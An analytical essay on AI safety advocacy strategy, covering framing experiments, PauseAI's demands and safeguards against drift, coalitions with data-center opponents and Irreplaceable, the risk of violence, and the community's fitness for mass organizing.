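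They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

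Headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The last column gives the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
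| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is capable of causing them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI is capable of causing them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI is capable of causing them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

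Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only clearly significant one. The exception is the May result for impact, a decrease consistent with distraction. Its p-value was very close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but the decrease did not recur in June with a larger sample. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

So individual readers can probably worry about both. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the result to argue that most fears about AI reinforce one another. But five headlines is little exposure, and institutions may behave differently from readers. A Senate committee with time for only one hearing, for example, has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, accepts the finding for individuals but leaves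 open whether the worries compete for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to support or sign a petition, but their main article does not give the results. Their experiments therefore show little about what would make people act. The experiments do weaken one argument for avoiding talk of extinction, since a coalition partner who cares about biased algorithms has little reason to fear that a warning about superintelligence will make the public stop caring about bias.

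### Which harm to lead with

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that campaigners should start with nearer harms and then connect them to wider reforms. After a chatbot contributes to a child's suicide, for example, parents might demand testing before release, outside audits and legal liability. The same rules could later cover catastrophic risks. The paper compares this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy, but admits that it won't happen automatically. A legislature might stop at age limits for chatbots.

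Public concern about one harm has led to both broad and narrow laws. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell killed herself after seeing large amounts of self-harm material online. Her father campaigned for the law that became the Online Safety Act of 2023, which also gives a regulator power over many other online harms. But in California, a 2025 law on companion chatbots made companies plan for users who talk about suicide and did nothing about the most powerful models. Safety advocates had to win a separate law on frontier AI, SB 53, that year.

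Even a broad audit rule may not address extinction risk, because an auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm needs different skills from one who checks whether a model can copy itself to another server. Someone who cares about extinction has to make sure the law requires both kinds of check.

Advocates who lead with extinction risk think their supporters will need to know the real reason for a policy when it gets complicated. A parent who joined because of chatbots may stop campaigning once her child's app has an age limit. Judging by the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed and the legislators who signed ControlAI's statement, the extinction argument can persuade people who get time to consider it, though neither group resembles random shoppers handed a leaflet.

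A simpler argument, from honesty, is that a campaigner whose main concern is extinction should say so and let people judge that reason. A volunteer recruited over job losses might otherwise find herself listed as a supporter of a worldwide halt she never had a chance to consider. If she learns this from a hostile journalist, she may doubt everything else the campaign told her.

Campaigners who start with nearer harms can also defend their approach as honest. The harms are real, and many of the campaigners sincerely care about them. Voters can check claims about their own jobs and children against experience, but they mostly have to take estimates of extinction risk on trust, so asking them to act on those estimates is not obviously more respectful.

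These positions are closer if campaigners are open about their motives. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends building a coalition around shared concerns, such as the concentration of power in a small elite, while making clear that safety advocates have their own agenda. The London march of February 2026 did something like this. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI UK had as many people there as its partner Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms. Each group could give its own reasons without pretending to share the other's.

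A campaign could also lead with human control of AI. In a Future of Life Institute poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, more than eight in ten likely US voters backed human oversight of AI, though respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and the wording of the less popular ones may have inflated the result. Losing control is much closer to what safety advocates fear than losing a job is, so a campaign about it would not replace their concern with a different one. It might also do better than a message about extinction, but neither the American test nor, apparently, the British one included it as a theme.

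### A fixed demand and a changing policy

A campaign can describe the danger accurately and still ask for the wrong policy. Leicht thinks a movement is bound to do so eventually. In this account, people join for a general idea and a specific demand, and they judge the movement by whether it wins that demand. If the leaders change the demand, some members feel betrayed and the movement may split. But good AI policy has to change often, because it depends on factors such as how competitive Chinese models are and whether progress comes from training or from the computing power a trained model uses when it runs.

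One of Leicht's examples is a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵ that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Its developer could then make it more capable by letting it reason for longer on each question, which takes computing power but no extra training. Better training methods also let companies get more ability out of the same number of operations. A movement whose members had marched for "10²⁵" would be defending a line that dangerous models could stay under.

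The other example is a pause at the level of GPT-4, which the Future of Life Institute's open letter effectively asked for in 2023. Companies have since released far better models, some of which anyone can download. Holding AI at that level today would mean trying to recall software that people already have.

Road safety campaigners can change their demands more easily. They can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, and everyone can judge their success by the number of road deaths. AI safety has no such measure, so a leader who wants to drop an old demand can't easily show members that a new one would save more lives. Leicht also cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but whose momentum did not carry over to other causes.

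A vaguer demand wouldn't solve the problem, because a politician can satisfy a call for "AI safety" with almost any law about AI. Modest demands such as transparency rules are more precise but, in Leicht's view, too dull to rally anybody. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a limited number of people will march for conditional demands too, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does.

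PauseAI agrees that a movement can't keep changing its demand, but draws the opposite conclusion. Da Rui and Fournes would give up the pause for a better measure, but they write that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand" and leave the details to policy organizations. In comments on the essay, Fournes added that the same constituency could support other measures, such as an international AI agency or ways of verifying a treaty. He also thinks a precise demand makes a movement harder for outsiders to take over.

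This is a better answer to the examples than to the argument behind them. PauseAI asks for a halt to frontier development until it is safe and under democratic control, a demand with no number to go out of date as models improve. But somebody still has to define "frontier" and "safe". If policy groups negotiate a treaty that allows some development to continue, PauseAI's members will have to decide whether they have won. Da Rui and Fournes may accept another measure, but Leicht's prediction is about whether the members would.

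The Future of Life Institute changed its demand between its pause letter and its superintelligence statement, and collected far more signatures the second time. This is only weak evidence against Leicht, because people who sign a letter have no ongoing involvement to withdraw. PauseAI has not yet tested whether its volunteers would stay after a similar change.

### Whether elite messages are more accurate

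Advocates who speak only to decision-makers also choose arguments their listeners will like. Some insiders have softened their views in public, and it is as easy to replace a real concern with a more appealing argument in a senator's office as on a leaflet. An adviser who fears losing control of AI might tell a hawkish senator that export controls on chips will keep America ahead of China. The senator may then vote for the controls, as she wanted. But he now believes America is in a race it must win, which gives him a reason to vote against slowing American companies down.

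Da Rui and Fournes complain that American hawks have long used the question "do you want China to win?" to justify unchecked development, and that this encourages China to race. They point out that a Communist Party plenum called for oversight of AI safety in 2024, that China added loss of control to its official list of AI risks in 2025, and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophe. This doesn't show that China would accept a halt, and they also mention reports that Beijing was preparing a $295 billion plan for data centers. But a briefing that presents China only as a reckless competitor leaves out facts a senator would need.

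PauseAI adapts its message to powerful people too. In a call to action after Coxon's resignation, Fournes suggested telling American policymakers that Trump might win a Nobel Peace Prize by negotiating a pause treaty with Xi Jinping. This substitutes a prize for human survival as the reason for a treaty. But a president would still have to negotiate the treaty to win the prize, whereas wanting to beat China would give him a reason to avoid it.

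The message tests all used members of the public, so they can't show whether advisers distort the argument more or less than campaigners do. A senator can question an adviser for half an hour, while a passer-by who is handed a leaflet can't question whoever wrote it. But anyone can photograph a misleading leaflet and publish a correction, and an adviser's critics may never find out what she told the senator.

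## Whether a mass movement becomes a general anti-AI movement

Even if campaigners describe the danger accurately, they can't control why people join them. Someone may come to a meeting about human extinction because a data center has raised her electricity bill, and people like her may eventually outnumber the founders. Critics of mass mobilization expect other aims to replace the founding one in this way, a process called movement drift, until a campaign against catastrophic AI risk becomes a movement against AI in general, with extinction as one complaint among many.

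### How a movement drifts

Members can shift a movement toward general opposition to AI by bringing their own grievances. In a comment on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter responds by focusing its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone raises data centers, volunteers stick to the facts and steer the conversation back to extinction.

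The estimate is one organizer's impression of a fairly small chapter. By the same account, the chapter had not yet drifted from its founders' message, since members with other priorities were still helping to deliver it. The risk of drift would be greater if those members could vote on what the chapter demands.

Allies can make a movement drift without changing any member's mind. Suppose a safety group brings 200 volunteers to a march and a union brings 5,000 people. The union will probably choose most of the speakers, and reporters will describe a protest about jobs. The volunteers care about extinction as much as before, but the public sees a movement about jobs.

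Politicians and companies can also capture a movement, using its support for their own ends. Another commenter on the PauseAI essay relayed a scenario in which AI companies set up a sham body to regulate themselves and get it a place on the panel that decides which AI research may continue. The panel then stops everyone else's research, while the companies continue their own and call it safety work. Someone replied that this would at least leave fewer companies racing. The commenter answered that it could also make the remaining companies more powerful and harder to regulate later.

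The commenter's historical example was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Farmers and merchants had complained for years about railroad rates, and in 1887 Congress created the Commission to keep those rates "reasonable and just". Five years later Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who was about to become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish it. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

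Historians disagree about how far the railroads captured the Commission. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that many railroads had wanted federal regulation because price wars were hurting them and their private agreements to fix prices kept breaking down. Albro Martin argued nearly the opposite in *Enterprise Denied* (1971). Congress gave the Commission real power over rates in 1906 and 1910, and the Commission then refused increases that the railroads badly wanted, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do. Martin argued that these refusals left the railroads short of money to invest.

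Kolko and Martin emphasize different periods, so the Commission may have suited the railroads while it was weak and become a burden as it grew stronger. Olney's letter is still a useful warning for AI campaigners, because he saw that a weak regulator could calm the public. A movement that disbands once a law has passed may not find out whether the regulator is weak or strong.

### What opponents of data centers want

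Safety groups' largest pool of potential allies is people who oppose data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, 48 percent strongly, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. Other pollsters found smaller majorities against data centers, with 65 percent opposed in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* and 57 percent in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published in late November.

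This opposition is new. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that the share of voters who supported building data centers in their area fell from 51 percent in March 2025 to about 25 percent in April 2026. Kennedy's (2026) *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* reports that, in two Pew surveys, the share of adults who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 percent in January to 49 percent in August.

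Very little of the opposition seems to be about AI. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Worries about AI itself accounted for most of the small remainder.

Change Research tested this more directly by wording a question about data centers in two ways. One version said they power technologies such as AI, and the other said only that they store information and process data. Mentioning AI raised opposition to building them nationally from 51 to 55 percent and barely changed opposition to local ones. The researcher Andy Masley reviewed several polls and also concluded that people mainly object to local environmental and economic harm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local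 utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*.

Local campaigns against data centers have won more than any AI safety group has. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures in Fortune's *data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). That total doesn't separate delays from cancellations, and a developer who loses in one county may build in another. But the largest technology companies planned to make $725 billion in capital investments in all of 2026, mostly in data centers, so delays and cancellations on this scale are a serious obstacle even for them.

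Companies can also satisfy many of these opponents without slowing AI down much. Oregon passed a law that makes data centers using at least 20 megawatts pay for their share of the electricity system, and the state's largest power provider raised their bills by 30 percent. Trump had technology companies sign a pledge to cover their own costs. If household bills stop rising and new cooling systems use less water, a safety group that relies on these allies could lose many of them.

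However, only 8 percent of the Americans who oppose data centers live near one. The rest may be reacting to news reports, or to electricity bills that a distant data center can raise. A company can't win them over by installing a quieter cooling system, because they don't live close enough to hear it. Some of them might listen to a wider argument about AI.

The alliance could also make AI safety look more partisan. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* that 90 percent of public comments at local government meetings were negative and that the backlash crossed party lines. But the people who comment are usually the angriest, and polls of the wider public show a partisan gap. In a July poll described in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53 percent of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three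 miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters.

### Irreplaceable and the October walkout

Irreplaceable is trying to combine these grievances with concern about extinction. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor union leaders founded it, and it launched in August 2026, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable makes three demands, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. A say means that ordinary Americans decide how AI gets used, a stake means an economy that works for everyone, and a slowdown means preventing the development of systems that pose existential risks.

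In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable says that in 2026 it wants to recruit people who are angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and what AI does to children. In 2027 it plans to bring unions, churches, parents and climate groups together to agree on a federal agenda, and in 2028 it plans to press every candidate to endorse that agenda. It wants binding rules enacted by January 1, 2030, including a legal barrier to AI that endangers humanity.

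On October 20 the group held walkouts in about 50 cities and college campuses. Outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, KQED counted about two dozen protesters, with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke there. In Boston, the planned subjects were jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). Public safety might include extinction, but that would not necessarily have been clear to a passing student.

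Irreplaceable never had extinction as its only aim, so this isn't strictly movement drift. The risk of drift is greater for the safety groups that joined it. Irreplaceable listed 22 partners for the walkout, including Stop the AI Race and Evitable, both focused on catastrophic risk. Most of the others work on older causes, such as climate, labor, immigration or women's rights, and none is a well-known conservative group. When the partners write their shared agenda in 2027, the safety groups will have few votes.

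They may still do well. The slowdown is already one of three founding demands, and the walkout's web page quotes Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon on the danger of extinction. A union leader may also care about extinction, especially after the warnings of September 2026. But someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 will think a law in 2030 comes too late, even if it includes everything she wants.

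### When drift would make people less safe

Drift toward general opposition to AI harms safety if the movement stops pressing for measures against catastrophe, accepts a deal that omits them, or wins a policy that raises the risk. Volunteers spending an evening talking about AI's water use does not by itself do harm.

A law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would serve both a safety movement and a general anti-AI movement. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks. A broader law could also protect someone who reports that a chatbot encourages children to harm themselves. The two groups would want nearly the same text, so neither would have to compromise.

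A ban on AI-generated actors in films would serve only the anti-AI aim. It could protect performers' incomes, but a company could obey it while training a model that nobody can control. A safety group that supported the ban would lose little except time and perhaps the goodwill of people who like the films. It would lose more if legislators passed the ban and felt they had dealt with AI.

The two aims would conflict over a ban on government agencies using AI or working with AI companies. Public employees might support the ban to protect their jobs, and other people might support it because they distrust the companies. But Britain's AI Security Institute can test advanced models only because it works with the companies that build them, and a government without AI tools might find it harder to stop AI-assisted cyberattacks. A safety group whose allies demanded such a ban would have to oppose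 them in public or keep quiet about a policy it thought dangerous.

A local ban on data centers is harder to judge. Companies need data centers to train more powerful models, so stopping construction could buy time. Suppose the country's AI computing capacity would otherwise double every year. It would then grow eightfold in three years. If bans stop a fraction f of each year's new construction, capacity grows each year by a factor of 2 − f, and

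years to grow eightfold = log 8 / log(2 − f)

If bans stop a fifth of construction, this takes about three and a half years, a delay of roughly six months. If developers then build half the blocked projects in other counties, the delay shrinks to about three months. These numbers are illustrative. The real delay to dangerous AI could be shorter, because a company short of computing power can give its newest model priority over its customers, and better chips and training methods let it do more with the buildings it has.

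Six months might still be worth having, particularly if governments used them to agree on rules. But developers could also move abroad, where American inspectors have no authority. Enforcing a treaty to pause AI would depend on knowing where the largest data centers are and what companies run on them, which could be harder if the data centers were scattered across countries that might never sign. Existing data centers would also become more valuable, which would help the companies that already own the most.

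A safety advocate could therefore reasonably support a national halt to construction that ends when companies accept outside safety checks, because the halt would give companies a reason to accept them. She has much less reason to support a county ban that only moves a building to the next county. Many of her neighbors would prefer the county ban, because they want the building gone and may not care what happens inside it elsewhere.

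### The coalition view

Supporters of a broad coalition think safety advocates should accept some of this risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI, and that whoever organizes a constituency will shape the result. On this view, if safety advocates stay out because other people's complaints are too mixed, those people will write the law without them. McCoy thinks protests about jobs, surveillance and data centers all respond to the same underlying problem, which is that a few billionaires are accountable to nobody.

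John Sherman, a video producer who campaigns on extinction risk, made a more practical case. He told Transformer that advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer gives the example of an imagined Ohio family. The father is uneasy about AI policies at his job, nobody is sure what a teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and a developer is building a data center behind the neighborhood school. The family has reasons to distrust AI companies without first worrying about superintelligence. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, and suggests that the issue may not get onto the agenda without a coalition.

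That argument better explains how a coalition could come to include extinction risk in its demands than why the coalition would keep it there. Leicht fears an "omnicause", a movement that takes on everyone's complaints and ends up with a law that leaves out existential risk. This could happen through a deal like Senator Blackburn's short-lived one in 2025, which spared state laws on children and artists but not those on extreme risks. Coalition partners who get most of what they want may see little reason to hold out for the rest.

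In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) offers the nuclear freeze campaign as a more encouraging precedent. It grew out of the antiwar left, but its supporters came to include retired admirals, labor unions, advocates of a balanced budget and the Catholic bishops. In 1980 a freeze proposal won 59 percent of the vote in Massachusetts districts that also voted for Reagan. Lovely credits the simplicity of the demand, which people could understand without knowing the differences between missiles.

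The nuclear freeze campaign shows that a very mixed coalition can stay on its subject, but its members all wanted the same thing, even if for different reasons. No smaller concession would have satisfied one part of the coalition and led it to leave. An AI campaign would come closest to that example by making a halt to dangerous systems its one shared demand, which would mean turning away people who only want cheaper electricity.

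*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is a looser kind of coalition. More than 40 organizations endorsed its call to keep humans in charge of AI, including Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Christian leaders, parents' groups and unions. PauseAI and ControlAI could endorse it without sharing members, money or leaders with anyone, so the other groups got no say over what PauseAI tells a legislator. This arrangement protects each group's independence, but it doesn't commit any of them to act.

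### PauseAI's safeguards

PauseAI takes a narrower view and uses its rules to try to prevent drift. Every chapter adopts a charter, a mission statement, shared public positions and a code of conduct. Chapters can add to these but not contradict them, and every member signs the code. Local groups pass media requests to their national chapter, which passes important ones to the central communications director. If a chapter abandons the mission, the central organization can withdraw the chapter's license to use the PauseAI name. The central organization also plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, but had not finished arranging this by mid-2026.

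Da Rui and Fournes also want PauseAI to keep its distance from general anti-AI feeling. They worry that people will see the group as Luddites, opposed to technology as such, and they think that impression would be slow to undo. Their warning signs include supporters starting to call themselves anti-technology.

These rules should work fairly well against a chapter that goes its own way. They don't stop members from leaving for a group they like better, or a larger ally from saying what it wants at a joint march. They also give the central staff so much power that anyone who captured the center would control the whole federation. When a commenter raised the risk of capture, PauseAI replied that it relies on a clear demand, a structure that balances central and local power, and members who are suspicious of the industry to prevent it.

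The federation has had at least one small success. A volunteer in Australia suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would rate companies by their contribution to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter who had worked on climate change warned that this could produce the kind of sham the commenter had described, and gave examples of greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. A movement that includes experienced campaigners from other causes may therefore be better at spotting capture, even though those campaigners also bring other aims.

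PauseAI is more involved with other causes than its rules suggest. It has marched with groups that oppose AI's present harms, and in 2026 it ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used worries about employment to introduce the risk of extinction. In France the campaign involved six partner organizations, held three simultaneous demonstrations and collected more than 70 personal testimonies. PauseAI has not published figures on how many participants went on to campaign about extinction. If few did, it would have recruited the kind of member its Australian director worries about.

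### The risk of violence

A movement that attracts angry people may also attract violent ones. After the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house on April 10, 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in his backpack. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years.

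PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", and its policy is to publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence. The Center for AI Safety had similarly parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

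The attack gave OpenAI's Chris Lehane an opportunity to blame "doomers", but lasting damage to the safety groups is hard to find. About as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in September as in February, and PauseAI's British chapter held what may have been its largest march in November. Public opinion and march turnout are weak measures of an organization's standing, since a legislator could share the public's worry and still avoid being photographed with PauseAI.

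It is also unclear whether a broad movement would be more dangerous than a narrow one. Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to many attacks on oil executives. But the man arrested in April already had access to a group that offered peaceful ways to act. Many of the people who cheered the attack on social media seemed to dislike rich executives and have no connection to AI safety. A general anti-AI movement would recruit more of those people and have less power to expel them. A movement focused on extinction can enforce stricter rules, but it tells its members that a few companies may be about to kill everyone, which a desperate person could take as a reason to break those rules.

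## Whether the AI safety community is suited to mass organizing

A code of conduct may help PauseAI exclude violent people, but the group also has to recruit thousands of ordinary people. Much of that recruiting would fall to the AI safety community, which until 2023 mostly tried to persuade researchers and donors. Some of its members doubt that people with their habits can build a mass movement.

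### What organizing demands

People usually join a movement because someone they know already belongs to it. *Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980) found this by comparing how several movements recruited. Most American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, had joined through friends, relatives or acquaintances. The Hare Krishna movement was an exception. It recruited many members from among strangers in public places, because its existing members had largely cut their ties to outsiders and had few people left to invite.

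Doug McAdam could measure such ties among the Freedom Summer applicants because the application form asked them to list at least ten people who should hear about their activities. He compared 720 people who went to Mississippi with 239 who withdrew, and counted how many of the people each applicant listed were also volunteers. In a 1993 paper with Ronnelle Paulsen, he added that a friend's example may not be enough if a person's other ties discourage taking part. A lawyer whose friend campaigns against AI may still decide not to join if her colleagues would find her involvement embarrassing.

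Recruits also have to learn to lead. Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compares more and less active local chapters of two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. The chapter leaders Han calls lone wolves did most of the work themselves and relied on expertise, for instance to comment on proposed rules. Mobilizers asked as many people as possible to do something quick, such as signing a petition. Organizers gave members real responsibility and coached them until they could lead others. The most active chapters combined mobilizing with organizing.

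AI safety groups have plenty of experience writing expert comments, and the Future of Life Institute has collected signatures on a large scale. These groups have had much less practice training newcomers to run meetings.

### Who belongs to the community

EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which summarizes other people's estimates, puts the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. Even the smallest target discussed earlier, 200 people in each of 50 House districts, would require about nine times as many people.

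The AI safety community's members also resemble one another, judging by surveys of effective altruists, who overlap heavily but not completely with AI safety workers. The effective altruists who answered a 2024 survey were mostly white men, with an average age of 32. In the movement's 2019 survey, more than four in five respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, while about seven in ten American adults have a religion. This matters for organizing because the nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly when whole churches joined, and people who don't belong to a church are badly placed to recruit one.

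Transformer reported that the people at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 were mostly men and nearly all white. The same article cites a 2025 report in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. If so, the community has few women, even though they would be easier to recruit than men.

Living and working among like-minded people makes recruitment through friends harder. An AI researcher in Berkeley may have dozens of friends who care about extinction, but most of them heard the argument years ago. A speaker at one American protest wrote in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most of the crowd already thought AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. The San Francisco march that July was expected to draw a more mixed crowd. Trazzi quoted an estimate beforehand that about half the protesters would come from outside the community,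 and *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported that hundreds attended.

### Habits that make organizing harder

AI safety researchers learn to state their beliefs as probabilities, which makes slogans uncomfortable. The marcher who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* felt conflicted about joining chants that predicted victory, and joked that nobody would hold a failure against the marcher's Brier score. A Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. For a single event it is

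score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who chants "we will stop it" as a literal forecast and turns out to be wrong gets a 1, the worst possible score. Someone who had said 15 percent gets about 0.02. The marcher still thought organizers should keep using the chants until someone invented something better.

Hedging doesn't have to stop anyone from campaigning, though. An Australian campaigner wrote that he at first gave a pause treaty about a 15 percent chance, and he worked for one anyway.

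Members also criticize their own side in public. In their appeal for donations, da Rui and Fournes wrote that people at the assembly after PauseAI's London march had come to support a pause. A supporter who had been there, and was considering a donation, replied underneath that people had sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organizing groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. This correction makes their claim much less credible, which was useful to donors, but a hostile journalist could use it too.

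Comparing causes by expected value, the average benefit of an action weighted by the chance of each result, also makes organizing difficult, because organizers can't prove beforehand that their work will succeed. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to explain AI risk, told Transformer that people in the field rarely act without "absolute concrete proof" that something will work. One of PauseAI Australia's founders, who works in IT automation, found the measures of success much vaguer in advocacy than in his job.

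Technical work also carries more prestige. EA Crux Project lists the field's main bottleneck as a talent pipeline built too much around researchers, and a commenter on PauseAI's appeal suspected that advocacy groups have lower status than research groups. Even so, some of the field's most prominent people see the problem. Transformer reports that 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed in 2024 about the community's biggest mistakes, and their main complaints included overly theoretical arguments and insularity.

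### The march that has not happened

The low number of pledges for MIRI's march on Washington looks like strong evidence that the AI safety community is poorly suited to mass organizing. One supporter complained that there must be more people in AI safety than the thousand or so who had pledged.

Even if all 1,100 full-time workers had pledged, they would have supplied about 1 percent of the 100,000 marchers that MIRI wanted, so each would have had to bring about 90 other people. The shortfall is therefore better evidence that members have recruited few outsiders than that they are unwilling to march.

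The design of the pledge may be partly to blame. Its designer wrote in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that small protests may not be worth the effort. A conditional pledge protects people from traveling to an embarrassingly small march. But people considering it see only how many strangers have signed up, while the applicants McAdam studied went to Mississippi because their friends were going. The wait could also last months or years, according to the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, and volunteers get no practice in the meantime.

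### The hunger strikes outside Anthropic

Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike on November 23, 2026, is an exception to the reluctance Pho found among AI safety advocates. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wanted Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement, stop developing AI altogether, spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and add a notice titled "AI might kill everyone" to its products.

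Even this protest shows the community's habits of qualifying claims and weighing alternatives. The notice uses the word "might", and Callender offered to stop if something else, such as work on improving human cognition, became "a better marginal use of my time". A second person joined on the second day, and several others sat with Callender around empty plates on Thanksgiving.

An earlier striker, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter, fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days in 2025. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the strike got press coverage but no response from Anthropic. It also divided effective altruists. In the discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, one member reported the post to the moderators because publicity might encourage others to harm themselves. Another thought effective altruists were far too quick to decide that hunger strikes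 don't work.

Some members have asked why people who expect extinction don't do more. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* lists pickets, roadblocks and occupations of AI companies' offices, most of them borrowed from the British climate movement. A few people do make personal sacrifices. About a hundred stood in the rain outside Anthropic on November 19, the day its shares began trading, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports arrests.

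Still, reluctance to take drastic action is weak evidence that people can't organize. Someone may reasonably think a hunger strike is dangerous and unlikely to work, and spend the month training volunteers instead. Fasting for 30 days also doesn't show that a person can recruit others.

### The dispute around PauseAI US

Many people in AI safety have friends at the AI companies, and PauseAI US has made those friendships a point of conflict. In the comments on PauseAI's appeal, one member of the community accused Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, of repeated personal attacks on him and others in the field. He said he had asked both PauseAI organizations to object to the attacks and that they had refused. He still told some people that PauseAI US was worth a donation if it matched their values.

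A PauseAI US employee replied that Elmore does confront people who join AI companies, and agreed with her that working there is wrong, even in sales or design. He said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. Another reader liked many of Elmore's posts and thought it useful that somebody made the community uncomfortable.

McAdam and Paulsen's work suggests that this approach would put off insiders, since they could lose friends by joining PauseAI US. A nurse in Ohio who knows nobody at Anthropic would have no such friends to lose, and might trust the group more because it is distant from the industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also sees closeness to the companies as the larger problem and wants humanists to lead instead. But the public may not tell the two PauseAI organizations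 apart, so a quarrel in one could hurt recruitment for both.

### Volunteers who learned to organize

PauseAI's volunteers are the best evidence that the community can do mass organizing, partly because many of them never belonged to its technical side. A mathematics teacher in Australia with no political connections began writing to politicians in early 2025 and has met some of them. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter.

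One person writing good letters is close to what Han calls a lone wolf, so these successes alone don't amount to organizing. PauseAI Australia has gone further by passing on what it learned. The IT worker spent about six hours on his first email to a politician. New volunteers now get sample emails, and an experienced member can come to their first meeting or talk it over with them afterward.

Some chapters have also trained their own successors. Da Rui and Fournes report that volunteers who attended PauseAI's 2025 training conference went on to run campaigns and train two further generations of volunteers, some of whom founded or now lead other national chapters. The current leader of the Spanish chapter joined only in 2025. This account comes from people who stayed with PauseAI and were helping it raise money, and PauseAI has not published how many of the people it trained have left.

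### What follows if the fit is poor

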